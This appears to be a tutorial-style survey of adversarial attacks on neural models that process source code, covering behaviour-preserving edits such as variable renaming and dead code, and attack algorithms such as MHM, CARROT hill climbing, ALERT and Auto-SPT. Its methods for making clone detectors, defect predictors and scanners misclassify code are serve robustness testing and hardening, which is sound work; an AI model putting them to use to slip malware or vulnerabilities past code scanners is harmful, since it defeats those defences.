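# Measuring and improving the robustness of deep models that process programs

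## Models that process programs, and how small edits change their answers

A program-processing model is a neural network whose input is a computer program. Some of these models label the program, for example with the problem it solves or the kind of defect it contains. Others compare two programs, and still others generate text or code. A model is robust to an edit if it still gives the right answer afterwards. The edits of interest preserve the program's behaviour. Examples include renaming a variable, rewriting a loop in another form, and adding a line that never runs. Many models that score well on ordinary test programs give wrong answers after edits like these.

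Take a short C function that checks whether a number is prime.

```c
int f(int n) {
    int i, prime = n > 1;
    for (i = 2; i < n; i++)
        if (n % i == 0) prime = 0;
    return prime;
}
```

In a second version, one variable has a new name.

```c
int f(int n) {
    int i, maxindex = n > 1;
    for (i = 2; i < n; i++)
        if (n % i == 0) maxindex = 0;
    return maxindex;
}
```

A third version keeps the old name and adds a branch that can never run, because its condition is the constant 0.

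```c
int f(int n) {
    int i, prime = n > 1;
    for (i = 2; i < n; i++)
        if (n % i == 0) prime = 0;
    if (0) prime = i + n;
    return prime;
}
```

All three versions return the same value for every n, and an optimising compiler removes both the names and the dead branch. A non-robust classifier that sorts programs by the problem they solve may label the first version correctly, but label the second as a program that finds the largest element of an array, and put the third in yet another class.

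In *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked two classifiers of C and C++ programs by changing only names. In one case, renaming the variable "a" to "argc" made the classifier give a wrong answer. In another, renaming "sushu" to "maxindex" did the same. "Sushu" is Chinese for "prime number", written in Latin letters, so the original name revealed the correct answer. The renamed programs still compiled and produced the same output as before on the test inputs.

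To explain such flips, Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from work on images. A feature f(x) is a number that the network computes from the input x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some positive ρ. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst permitted edit, E[inf y·f(x′)] ≥ γ for some positive γ, where the infimum (roughly, the minimum) runs over all permitted versions x′ of x. A detector for the word "sushu" is useful because the word turns up in programs about primes, but it isn't robust, because one rename removes the word. A handful of cases can't establish that this is the general mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues say only that names "may be" non-robust features. The explanation is plausible, though, because they removed comments and macros from the data and replaced strings and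 numbers with placeholders, which left names as nearly the only place for hints in human language.

### Three tasks

Huangzhao Zhang also led a larger, later study with other colleagues, *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022), better known by the name of its toolkit, CARROT. On three tasks, the study attacks a set of models, estimates their robustness and retrains them.

In functionality classification, a model predicts which problem a program solves. The dataset is OJ, short for Open Judge, a platform that automatically checks solutions to programming problems. It holds 52,000 C and C++ programs, 500 for each of 104 problems, so random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. All the programs compile and run correctly. For the 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues discarded the programs their C++ parser rejected and split the rest into 38,924 for training and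 9,718 for testing.

OJ is convenient for this kind of work because its labels depend on what a program computes. An edit that preserves the program's behaviour also preserves the correct label, so nobody has to label the edited program by hand. For many systems it is hard to know the right output, which software testers call the oracle problem. They get around it with metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs. For instance, someone can test a sine routine without knowing sin(x) for any x, by checking that sin(x) and sin(π − x) agree. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that apply the idea to program-processing models, and notes that the same activity is also called adversarial attack, counterfactual examples and obfuscation. Work under these different names doesn't always count the same things as failures.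 A purely metamorphic test only compares the two answers with each other, so a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the edit passes.

Clone detection is the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Syntactic clones are near-copies, and older tools find them by matching tokens, trees or graphs. Semantic clones do the same thing but share little text. The older tools had limited success with these, and researchers turned to neural networks in response, according to *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities* (2022). OJClone, a common benchmark, consists of pairs of OJ programs, which count as clones if they solve the same problem. It has about 14 non-clone pairs for every clone pair, the ratio expected from pairing programs at random from 15 equally large problems. A model that always answered "not a clone" would therefore be right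 about 93% of the time without finding any clones. Because accuracy is a poor measure on such data, researchers tend to report F1, which combines the share of real clones that the model finds with the share of its reported clones that are real.

Defect prediction is the task of determining whether a program is faulty, and in what way, without running it. The data are submissions to CodeChef, a programming contest site, grouped into four classes by outcome. At least in principle, this is the hardest of the three tasks to do from surface cues, because correct and faulty attempts at the same problem use much the same vocabulary and may differ by a single character.

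### How the models take in code

The simplest input is a sequence of tokens, the smallest units of the language: keywords such as `for`, operators such as `%`, brackets, constants and identifiers. An identifier is a name the programmer chooses for a variable or function. In C, it can be any combination of letters, digits and underscores that doesn't begin with a digit and isn't on a short list of reserved words, so identifiers are easy to rename.

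Another form of input is the abstract syntax tree (AST), which a parser builds from the tokens according to the language's grammar. For the condition `n % i == 0`, the top node is the comparison `==`. Its left child is the operator `%`, with `n` and `i` below it, and its right child is the constant `0`. The tree gives a model direct information about which parts belong together, which a token model has to learn.

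Pre-trained transformers also take tokens as input, but they learn from a large body of code before being fine-tuned on the task at hand. A transformer is a network in which every token's representation draws directly on those of the other tokens. In pre-training, developers typically hide some of the tokens and train the network to predict them from the rest. Asgari and colleagues distinguish these models from general-purpose language models such as GPT-4, which also learn from books and other text and can do a coding task from instructions alone.

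Seven models recur in the experiments.

| Model | Input | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | tokens | A recurrent network: it processes tokens in order and updates a running summary at each one |
| LSTM | tokens | A recurrent network with a separate memory cell, which helps it carry information over long stretches |
| LSCNN | tokens | Combines an LSTM with a convolutional network, which picks up patterns in short windows |
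| TBCNN | syntax tree | Slides a small filter over the tree, covering a node and its children at each step |
| ASTNN | syntax tree | Cuts the tree into one subtree per statement, encodes each, and runs a recurrent network over the results |
| CDLH | syntax tree | Made for clone detection: turns each program into a short binary code, so that clones get similar codes |
| CodeBERT | tokens, after pre-training | A transformer pre-trained on code together with descriptions in English |

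Zhang and colleagues found that renaming fooled ASTNN, a tree-based model, more often than it fooled their LSTM, even though ASTNN was more accurate on unmodified programs. On unmodified OJ programs, ASTNN reached 98.2% accuracy and the LSTM 92.9%. Both figures are high for a task with 104 classes, and ASTNN made about a quarter as many errors as the LSTM. An earlier LSTM had reached 88.0% on the same benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to their own model's larger number of parameters.

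This is less strange than it sounds, because a syntax tree adds structure but keeps the identifiers at its leaves. Renaming `prime` changes one repeated token for the LSTM and one repeated leaf for ASTNN. The dead branch in the third version of the function adds several tokens to the sequence and a subtree to the tree. None of the input forms in the table removes either edit before it reaches the network.

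### Why a small change is hard to define for code

Research on adversarial examples began with image recognition, where the size of a change is easy to measure. An image is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and an altered image x′ counts as close to the original x if the distance between the two lists is below a limit ε. When ε is small enough, people see no difference, so the correct label stays the same. The space of images is also continuous, so an attacker can use the gradient to find the direction that most increases the model's error, change every pixel slightly in that direction, and still have an image.

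Neither half of this works for programs. Tokens are discrete, so `prime` cannot be moved slightly towards `maxindex`. Networks turn each token into a vector, and gradients exist in that vector space, but a step along the gradient usually lands on a point that corresponds to no token. Similar text also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. In the prime-number function, replacing `i < n` with `i <= n` adds one character, but the loop now also divides n by itself and finds no remainder, so the function returns 0 (not prime) for every input. Renaming `prime` throughout changes many more characters and has no effect on behaviour.

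Attacks designed for natural language can also produce invalid code. Zhang and colleagues tried one that swaps words for others with similar vectors on 1,000 programs that the LSTM had classified correctly. It misled the model on 92.5% of them, but only 11.1% of the misleading programs were valid code, and most of the others did not compile. The attack had therefore really succeeded on about 10% of the sample, and counting the invalid programs would overstate its success rate ninefold. The method could not work at all against ASTNN, which takes a syntax tree as input, because a broken program has no syntax tree.

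For code, then, the definition of an adversarial example rests on behaviour. Let C be a model that classifies program x correctly as y. A program x̂ is an adversarial example against x, in the definition of Zhang and colleagues, if it meets three conditions:

- x̂ obeys all the lexical and grammatical rules of the language;
- for every legal input i, running x̂ on i gives the same output as running x on i;
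- C assigns x̂ to a class other than y.

This definition of an adversarial example does not limit how far the edited program may be from the original. Even a complete rewrite can qualify, provided that it behaves identically. There are infinitely many such rewrites, so no one can search them all, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. Researchers therefore fix a list of transformations, which are rules for editing a program that should preserve its behaviour, and look for adversarial examples only among the programs those rules can produce. Any robustness figure is therefore relative to the list used to measure it.

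Because programs are discrete, one edit can also disrupt a model far more than a slight shift in a pixel, as Bielik and Vechev (2020) stress in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*. They worked on type inference, where the model predicts whether the value at each place in a program is a number, a string and so on. Their example is a small JavaScript function that turns a colour code into numbers, with a parameter called `hex`. Renaming the parameter to `color` changes no types in the program, but the model then predicts with a confidence of 0.9 that `color`, a string, is a number. It also gets the type of the neighbouring call to `substring` wrong. Its prediction for the function `parseInt` remains correct, but the confidence drops from 1.0 to 0.6. The models use the whole program, often hundreds of lines, for each prediction, so an edit in one place can affect predictions everywhere else.

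How an attacker finds such edits depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can use its gradients to see which tokens matter most, while a black-box attacker can only submit programs and look at the outputs. The black-box attack of Zhang and colleagues needs the probability that the model gives to the correct class, because it usually keeps a rename that lowers this probability even if the final answer hasn't changed yet. If a service returned only a label, the attacker couldn't tell whether a rename had helped until the label changed.

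### Who needs robustness

The relevant measure of robustness depends on whether anyone gains from the model's mistakes. A malware writer wants to get past the scanner, can rewrite the program as often as needed, and has to succeed only once. The same is true of a contributor who tries to slip a vulnerability into a software project, or a student who disguises copied homework from a clone detector. Asgari and colleagues describe an automated build pipeline that screens new code, where an altered vulnerability can go undetected and ship. For tools like these, the relevant measure is accuracy under attack, which is the model's accuracy when each test program is replaced by the worst version an attack has found.

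A code search tool faces no such opponent, but its users write code differently from one another. One names a counter `i`, another `count`, and a third uses a word from a language other than English. Asgari and colleagues list uneven results for people with different coding styles or levels of English as one consequence of weak robustness. The worst possible renaming matters little here because no one is looking for it. The relevant measure is how often the tool fails across the styles people use. A model could do acceptably on that measure and still fail badly under attack, so results from one setting shouldn't be assumed to hold in the other.

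In both settings, the edit is in the input to a model that is already in use. Attacks that plant poisoned examples in the training data are a separate subject.

An evaluation has five steps. First, the evaluator chooses which transformations to allow and checks that they preserve the program's behaviour. Second, the evaluator searches the allowed edits for ones that make the model fail. Third, the evaluator uses these failures to estimate the share of inputs for which an attacker can change the model's answer. This estimate may be too low, because the search can miss edits that work. Fourth, the developers harden the model, usually by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Fifth, the evaluator runs a new attack on the hardened model instead of reusing the old adversarial examples, because an attacker will also search again and may use transformations that were absent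 from the training.

"Detection" has several meanings in this literature. It usually refers to the attack step, in which a tool produces adversarial examples so that the developer can find a model's weak points before someone else does. The subtitle of the CARROT study, "Detection, Estimation, and Enhancement", uses the word this way. In some papers on defences, it means filtering programs before they reach a model in use, by spotting those that look manipulated and refusing to classify them. "Clone detection" and "defect detection" are tasks that the models themselves perform.

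## Choosing the code changes to test and checking that they preserve meaning

An evaluator first decides which edits to allow. This choice affects how robust a model looks and can change which of several models looks best. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) attacked four clone detectors that rate the distance between two programs from 0 (clones) to 1 (not clones). A robust detector rates the distance between a program and its rewritten version close to 0. With four common edits, the average distance was 0.067 to 0.285, depending on the detector. With 20 new edits, it was 0.721 to 0.947. The detector built on an embedding model from Snowflake did best against the common edits but came third against the new ones.

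### Programs within k edits

Let T(x) be the set containing the program x and every program that one allowed edit to x can produce. T^2(x) is the set of programs that can be produced from x with at most two edits. In general, T^1(x) = T(x), and for k > 1, T^k(x) is the union of T(x′) over all programs x′ in T^(k−1)(x).

For a given list of edits and k, a model is robust on x if it gives the right answer for every program in T^k(x). Because T(x) includes x itself, T^k(x) contains the sets for all smaller k. Adding another kind of edit or raising k can therefore lower a model's robustness but never raise it. For example, the same model could be 80% robust to renaming but 60% robust to renaming plus dead code.

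The sets grow quickly. The prime-number function has three variables, `n`, `i` and `prime`. With 1,000 candidate names, renaming alone puts about 3,000 programs in T(x) and about a billion in T^3(x).

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, define a k-adversary, an attacker who picks the most damaging sequence of k edits. Many edits need a parameter, such as the new name for a variable or the text for a print statement. Let q be a sequence of k edits together with their parameters, and let q(x) be the resulting program. The loss L(w, q(x), y) is a number that grows as the network, with weights w, gives less probability to the correct answer y. The k-adversary looks for

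max L(w, q(x), y) over all q in Q^k,

where Q^k contains every such sequence. If doing nothing counts as an edit, the programs q(x) are exactly the members of T^k(x).

Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The corresponding problem for images is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems are easier than PSPACE-hard ones. No practical attack will find the worst program every time, so a failed attack doesn't prove that T^k(x) contains no adversarial examples. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack tries each sequence of edits with blanks in place of the parameters, then uses the model's gradients to fill in the blanks.

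A transformation's parameters, such as the text in an inserted print statement, make a large difference. code2seq, a model that predicts a function's name from paths through its syntax tree, had an F1 of 41.4 on unmodified Java functions. Inserting a print statement with random text lowered this by 3.8 points, and inserting one with text chosen to mislead the model lowered it by 10.2. An evaluator who reports only that print statements were inserted, and not how their text was chosen, leaves out much of what defines the test.

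### The main kinds of edit

Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 papers from 2019 to September 2024 and counted 121 different transformations. Many of these belong to four families. The table gives one example of each family, using the prime-number function, and the share of the papers that used that family.

| Family | Original line | Edited line | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `return prime;` | `return maxindex;` (and likewise everywhere else) | 86.5% |
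| Dead code | `return prime;` | `if (0) prime = i + n; return prime;` | 64.5% |
| Loops and conditions | `for (i = 2; i < n; i++) {...}` | `i = 2; while (i < n) {... i++;}` | 58% |
| Comments | `return prime;` | `return prime; /* result */` | 9% |

Renaming covers several different edits. An evaluator can replace `test_counter` with a placeholder such as `var1`, random characters such as `Bq41wD71`, a word of similar meaning, or a name taken from another program. A name from a program with a different label is a harder test than a placeholder, because it adds a false hint as well as removing the original one.

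Dead code offers the same opportunity, since a branch that never runs can hold lines copied from a program that does something else. Asgari and colleagues suggest that the two families may be popular because evaluators can choose the content and use it to carry over features from programs with other labels. Deleting code, such as a variable that the program never uses, also belongs here.

Edits to loops and conditions involve fewer choices. Researchers exchange `for` and `while` loops, swap the two branches of an if-else and negate its condition, or rewrite `a > b` as `b < a`.

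Edits to comments and formatting are the least explored. The review's summary gives 6% as the share of papers that edit comments, but it lists four such papers out of 45, which is 9%. These edits test a model only if they change its input. Zhang and colleagues stripped comments from their data, so an added comment would never have reached their models. Extra spaces are likewise lost when a C parser produces the tokens. A language model that reads raw text does receive them, but in Python, changing the indentation can change the program's meaning.

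In *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2022) compared how much different families of transformations harm model performance. They wrote 27 transformations for Java and 24 for Python, and tested six-layer transformers on functions from GitHub. One task was code search, where the model ranks functions by how well they fit an English query. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the right function (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on), averaged over all queries.

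| Edit | Fall in search score, Java | Fall in search score, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 42% | 38% |
| Inserting or deleting statements and comments | 27% | 23% |
| Restructuring loops and conditions | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In code completion, inserting and deleting code lowered performance slightly more than renaming did (11% against 10% in Java), and restructuring again lowered it by less than 1%. The effect of inserted code also depended on its position. Junk code at the front of a Python function cut the search score by 88%, compared with 15% in the middle and 11% at the end.

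Ramakrishnan and colleagues found similar results two years earlier with older kinds of network. Unrolling a while loop lowered their models' F1 by at most 0.4 points, whereas wrapping code in a try-catch block lowered it by up to 9.4. All these models would have seemed robust if tested only on loop rewrites.

These results come from older, small models trained for one task, and the families may rank differently for the large language models of 2026. The 42% figure for renaming in code search also overstates the model's weakness, because Li and colleagues replaced names with placeholders, which removed real evidence about what the function is for. A person searching for a function by an English description would also do worse without the names.

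### Why no tool can check every edit

Suppose a tool could decide whether any two programs behave alike. Take the prime-number function `f`, and write a second version that first runs another routine, `g`, which takes no input and produces no output.

```c
int f2(int n) {
    g();
    return f(n);
}
```

The two versions behave alike if and only if `g` finishes. The tool could therefore determine whether any given routine finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all routines. Hooda and colleagues cite a more general theorem, published by H. G. Rice in 1953, that covers every non-trivial question about what a program computes. The theorem rules out a checker for arbitrary pairs of programs, but people can still prove that a particular kind of edit is safe. In practice, evaluators use safe rules, run tests, or require something weaker than equivalence.

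Some transformations are safe by construction because the tool applies them only where conditions that preserve the program's meaning hold. To rename a variable in C, for example, the tool must choose a legal identifier and change every use of the variable and nothing else. It must also make sure that the new name doesn't clash with another name in the same part of the program, a condition that is easy to overlook.

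```c
int total = 0;
void add(int c) { total += c; }
```

If a tool renames `c` to `total`, the function becomes `void add(int total) { total += total; }`. This still compiles, but it now doubles its argument instead of changing the global variable.

Names that other files use cause a different problem. Here one file defines a function and another calls it.

```c
/* primes.c */
int is_prime(int n) { return f(n); }

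/* main.c */
int is_prime(int n);
int main(void) { return is_prime(7); }
```

A tool that processes `primes.c` alone may rename `is_prime` to `check` while another file still calls `is_prime`. Each file compiles separately, but linking them into one program fails because `is_prime` is no longer defined. Python has no linking step, so the error may not appear until the program reaches the call. Renaming a parameter can also break callers. A Python caller may write `f(n=7)`, which fails once `n` has a new name, while Java isn't affected because it passes arguments by position. To avoid these problems, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, rename only local variables, which no other function can refer to by name.

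Published lists contain rules that, as written, can change what a program does. One rule from Li and colleagues turns `x < y` into `!(y >= x)`. With x = 1 and y = 2, the original is true and the replacement is false. The correct replacement is `!(x >= y)`. The mistake may be in their description and not in their code. Another of their rules replaces integer types with floating-point types, which in Java changes the value of 7/2 from 3 to 3.5. The review by Asgari and colleagues converts a `for` loop to a `while` loop by moving the update to the end of the body. If the body contains a `continue`, the new loop skips the update and may run forever. Li and colleagues avoid this in their example by repeating the increment just before the `continue`.

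Whether inserting a print statement preserves a program's meaning depends on how meaning is defined. Ramakrishnan and colleagues class the change as preserving meaning, which is reasonable for a log message in a large application. But an OJ program's printed output is its answer, so an extra line of output makes a correct program wrong.

**Compiling and running tests.** Compiling catches broken syntax, and running the program before and after the edit catches many changes in behaviour. But tests only cover the inputs someone thought of. Suppose a faulty tool changes the loop condition in the prime-number function from `i < n` to `i * i < n`. The new version wrongly classifies the squares of primes, such as 4, 9, 25 and 49, as prime, but is right about every other number. It would still pass a test suite with the inputs 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 10.

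Bielik and Vechev allow edits that change a program's behaviour, as long as the correct answer stays the same. They define a set Δ(x) of valid modifications of an input x, and the model must give the correct answer, or decline to answer, after any combination of them. Their task is type inference, where valid modifications include changing integer literals, as Asgari and colleagues note. Replacing 16 with 10 changes what a program computes, but both are numbers, so the type stays the same.

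This makes more edits available, but each one is valid only for particular tasks. Changing a constant in an OJ program may make the solution wrong, and in defect prediction it may introduce the defect that the model is supposed to find. An edit can also preserve a program's behaviour but change the right answer. If the task is to flag unused variables, inserting one changes what the model should report. Authorship attribution, one of the tasks that Yang and colleagues attack, is less clear-cut, because after a tool has renamed all the variables in a program, part of its style no longer comes from the original author. An evaluator therefore has to check that an edit preserves the correct label as well as the program's output.

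### Letting a language model write the transformations

Writing meaning-preserving transformations by hand is slow, and many studies reuse the same few. Hooda and colleagues count only eight distinct kinds in the earlier work they compare. Their system, Auto-SPT, automates this process in three steps.

First, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes new transformations. Each prompt contains five Python programs, the list of earlier proposals, and an instruction to propose a transformation that differs from all those on the list. The 20 proposals include "Modular Arithmetic Distribution" and "Circular Buffer State Threading with Modular Iteration".

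Second, the language model writes a program that carries out each transformation on any Python source file. It produces 20 candidate implementations, and Auto-SPT scores each candidate T on n = 1,000 programs that come with unit tests:

R(T) = (1/n) Σ A(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)) · L(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)).

Here A is 1 if the edited program passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and L is the distance a clone detector assigns between the original and edited versions. An edit that breaks the program scores zero, however large that distance is. Third, a search applies the transformations one after another. After each round, it discards programs that are invalid or no longer equivalent to the original and keeps the five that are furthest from it.

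The language model writes the editing tool once, instead of editing each test program itself. The tool then treats every program the same way. This costs less than sending the model a request for each program, and other people can inspect and rerun the tool.

The implementations vary greatly in how many programs they work on. One of the new transformations changed 840 of 1,000 programs and left them passing their tests, while another did so for only 11. Hooda and colleagues compare their generated tools with hand-written ones for four familiar edits.

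| Edit | Hand-written tool | Generated tool |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming variables | 989 | 760 |
| Rewriting conditions | 680 | 458 |
| Exchanging `for` and `while` | 621 | 706 |
| Swapping if-else branches | 241 | 218 |

The generated tools did worse on three of the four edits, with a gap of 229 programs for renaming, although Hooda and colleagues describe the two sets of numbers as roughly the same. The counts also combine programs that dropped out because there was nothing to edit, which is harmless, with programs that dropped out because the edit broke them. An evaluator needs to know how many programs are in each group.

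Relying on unit tests is particularly risky in clone detection. If an edit changes a program's behaviour in a way that the tests miss, the two versions aren't clones. A detector that rates them as far apart is right, but its correct answer counts as a successful attack. Errors in the validity check therefore make a detector look less robust than it is. The programs in this study came from programming contests, where tests are plentiful, but code from ordinary projects often has few tests or none.

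Hooda and colleagues also measure whether a list of transformations is varied enough. Let D be the largest distance between any two programs that k edits from the list can produce from x. They define diversity as D for the full list, divided by the average D after removing one transformation. A value of 1 means that removing any single transformation leaves D unchanged. When they added more implementations of the same four familiar edits, diversity fell quickly, and going from 12 to 16 implementations barely strengthened the attack. The 20 new transformations stayed diverse, so an evaluator with limited time gains more from adding a new kind of edit than from adding another version of an old one.

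### Whether the edited code has to look natural

An edit can preserve a program's behaviour and still produce code that no programmer would write. Yang and colleagues give the example of a C function, `buffer_empty`, which has a parameter called `buffer`. The 2020 attack of Zhang and colleagues renames the parameter to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while Yang and colleagues' own attack, ALERT, renames it to `queue`. Both changes cause the model to make a wrong prediction. Yang and colleagues argue that only the second is a proper test, because people read code as well as compilers do. They cite an earlier finding that 21.7% of patches to the Eclipse and Mozilla projects were rejected over bad names or broken coding conventions.

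ALERT applies this idea by narrowing the set of allowed programs. A pre-trained model generates names that fit the surrounding code, and the attack keeps those closest in meaning to the original name. People rated the naturalness of its examples 3.95 on average, on a scale from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural), compared with 2.18 for the 2020 attack. Using only natural names, ALERT still succeeded in 53.6% of its attacks on a CodeBERT model that predicts vulnerabilities. But a natural name can be misleading. For example, a reader who sees `queue` in a function about buffers may reasonably wonder whether the data structure is a queue.

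The CARROT study measured naturalness by having nine volunteers look for unusual parts in 100 code snippets. On average, they noticed 0.42 per snippet in the original code and between 0.84 and 1.02 in attacked code. The attacks roughly doubled the number but added only about half an unusual part per snippet. Since people also find odd things in ordinary code, one strange name would be weak evidence that someone had tampered with a program.

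A later comparison was less favourable to CARROT. In *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), participants rated 450 pairs of snippets, each containing an original program and an adversarial example from one of three attacks. CARROT's examples averaged 2.94, while those from ALERT and CODA, the paper's own attack, averaged about 4.50. The two results don't contradict each other, because a snippet with a single odd name may get a low rating. ALERT scored 3.95 in one study and about 4.50 in the other, so ratings are comparable only within a study, not between different groups of people rating different code.

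How much naturalness matters depends on who makes the edits. A malware writer doesn't care how the code looks if only a scanner examines it, so an evaluator who excluded unnatural programs would overestimate the scanner's robustness. A contributor trying to slip a vulnerability into a project also has to get past a human reviewer, so unnatural edits are less of a danger there. When a code search tool has no adversary, evaluators learn little about its everyday failures by renaming `buffer` to something like `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, because hardly anyone would choose that name.

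Some code looks unnatural even without an attacker, because a machine produced it. Hooda and colleagues mention compiler optimisation and minification, which shortens names and removes spacing. A clone detector may process such code every day. The best standard for edited code is therefore its resemblance to the code the model will receive in use. Human ratings of naturalness are a good substitute only if people write that code by hand. When both attackers and ordinary users matter, the evaluator should measure robustness on two sets of edits, one restricted to natural edits and one unrestricted, and report the results separately.

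### Fixing and documenting the set

The evaluator should fix the set before attacking the model, since it is tempting to drop inconvenient edits afterwards.

1. State who or what produces the edits in practice, and whether a person will read the edited code.
2. List every transformation with a line of code before and after it, the languages it covers, and the conditions under which the tool applies it.
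3. Record the range of each parameter: the pool of candidate names, the text of inserted statements, and the places where they may go.
4. Set the maximum number of edits, k, and say whether one program may receive several kinds.
5. Run each transformation separately on a sample of programs. Compile them and run the tests, then read some of the edited programs by hand, including ones that passed. Report how many programs the edit left unchanged and how many it broke.
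6. Check that each edit preserves the correct answer for the task at hand.
7. Reserve at least one family of edits for testing the model after hardening, and keep it out of the training data.
8. Publish the transformation code, its version and the edited programs, so that others can test a different model on the same set.

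## Searching for changes that flip the model's answer

With the list of allowed edits fixed, the next step is the attack itself. Let p(x′) be the probability that the model gives to the correct label when its input is the program x′. The attack looks for

min p(x′) over all x′ in T^k(x).

This is the k-adversary's problem in another form, because the usual loss for a classifier is −log p.

The attack lowers p, the probability of the correct label, to make the model answer wrongly. The answer flips when another label gets a higher probability than the correct one. With two labels, this happens once p falls below 0.5. With the 104 labels of OJ, a model can be wrong at p = 0.49, and it can still be right at p = 0.02 if the other 103 labels share the remaining 0.98 evenly. Attacks minimise p anyway because almost every edit changes it a little, so progress can be measured before the label flips.

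Testing every possible variant of a program takes too long. About a billion programs are within three renames of the prime-number function, and testing them all at 1,000 predictions per second would take more than eleven days. Attacks therefore test a small sample, and they differ mainly in how they choose the next candidate and when they keep it.

### Random renaming and MHM

Random renaming is the simplest attack. It renames a random variable to a random unused name and runs the model on the changed program. If the model's answer is still right, the attack tries again until the answer is wrong or it reaches a limit on tries. It works even if the model returns only a label.

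The success of a random search depends on how common adversarial examples are. If a fraction q of the candidate changes flip the model's answer, N independent tries find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. When one candidate in 100 works, 100 tries succeed 63% of the time. When only one in 1,000 works, 100 tries succeed 10% of the time, and 2,000 tries succeed 86% of the time. A random search with a small budget can therefore miss uncommon adversarial examples and make a model look robust.

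The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), a 2020 attack by Zhang and colleagues, also proposes renames at random but uses p to decide which to keep. Each round has four steps.

1. The attack lists the variables and functions that the program defines and picks one of them, s, at random.
2. It picks a new name t at random from a vocabulary of legal identifiers, leaving out names that the program already defines.
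3. It replaces every s with t, which gives the program x′, and asks the model for p(x′).
4. It moves to x′ with probability min{1, (1 − p(x′)) / (1 − p(x))}, where x is the current program. Otherwise it stays at x.

A rename that lowers p always passes. One that raises p passes some of the time.

| p before | p after | Ratio | Chance that MHM accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 | 100% |
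| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 | 90% |

The last two rows show that the rule is stricter when the model is more confident. MHM usually rejects a change that raises p from 0.999 to 0.9999 but nearly always accepts one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.55, even though the second increase is much larger.

The rule comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a statistical method from the 1950s for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Its general form is

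min{1, π(x′)Q(x | x′) / (π(x)Q(x′ | x))},

where π(x) is the weight of x in the distribution and Q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Zhang and colleagues give each valid program a weight proportional to 1 − p. Because MHM picks variables and names uniformly, it is about as likely to propose a rename as to propose undoing it. The two Q terms roughly cancel, which leaves the ratio in step 4.

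In theory, an endless run visits every program in proportion to its weight. This guarantee is of limited use because a program with p = 0 has only twice the weight of one with p = 0.5, and a real attack stops after a fixed number of rounds. In practice, the rule helps because the search can sometimes accept a worse program and reach a better one from it.

The denominator of the acceptance ratio refers to the original program in the published pseudocode, but to the current one in the derivation. An implementation that follows the pseudocode always accepts a program whose p is below the starting value, even if the search has already reached a much lower p. The attack also needs precise probabilities. If a service rounds them to two decimals, a confident model returns p = 1.00 before and after most renames, so the ratio becomes 0/0 and the attacker cannot tell whether a rename lowered p.

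Zhang and colleagues ran MHM on 1,000 correctly classified OJ programs per model. It flipped the LSTM's answer on 71.3% of them and ASTNN's on 92.1%. All the resulting programs were valid because MHM makes only safe renames. The researchers also tested a word-swapping attack from natural language processing, which took days, while MHM took hours. Only 9.7% of the misleading programs from that attack were valid, and adding a language model trained on OJ programs to filter out implausible text raised the share only to 11.1%.

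### CARROT's hill climbing

The renaming attack in the CARROT study uses hill climbing to lower p. In each round, it picks a variable and n candidate names, then runs the model on each of the n resulting programs to get p. If the lowest of these values is below the current p, the attack keeps the rename that produced it. Otherwise, the program stays as it was, and the next round starts with new candidates.

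CARROT also uses the model's gradient to choose the candidates. Let e(s) be the embedding of the current name s, meaning the vector that stands for it in the network, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to e(s), which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. For a new name t, the score is

score(s → t) = g · (e(t) − e(s)) / ‖e(t) − e(s)‖.

The fraction is the unit vector (a vector of length 1) that points from e(s) to e(t). The score therefore measures how closely the direction of the rename matches the direction of the gradient. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two, with e(s) = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8).

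| e(t) | e(t) − e(s) | Unit vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −0.6 |

The attack chooses the name at (1, 1). The name at (0, 0) has a negative score, so the gradient predicts that using it would make the model more certain of the right answer.

These scores are only estimates, because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at e(s), and the slope may be quite different at e(t). So the attack still has to run the model on the best-scoring names before it keeps one, but it can skip the rest. The LSTM in the 2020 experiments had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, so testing each one as a replacement for a single variable would take thousands of model calls, whereas one gradient calculation scores them all.

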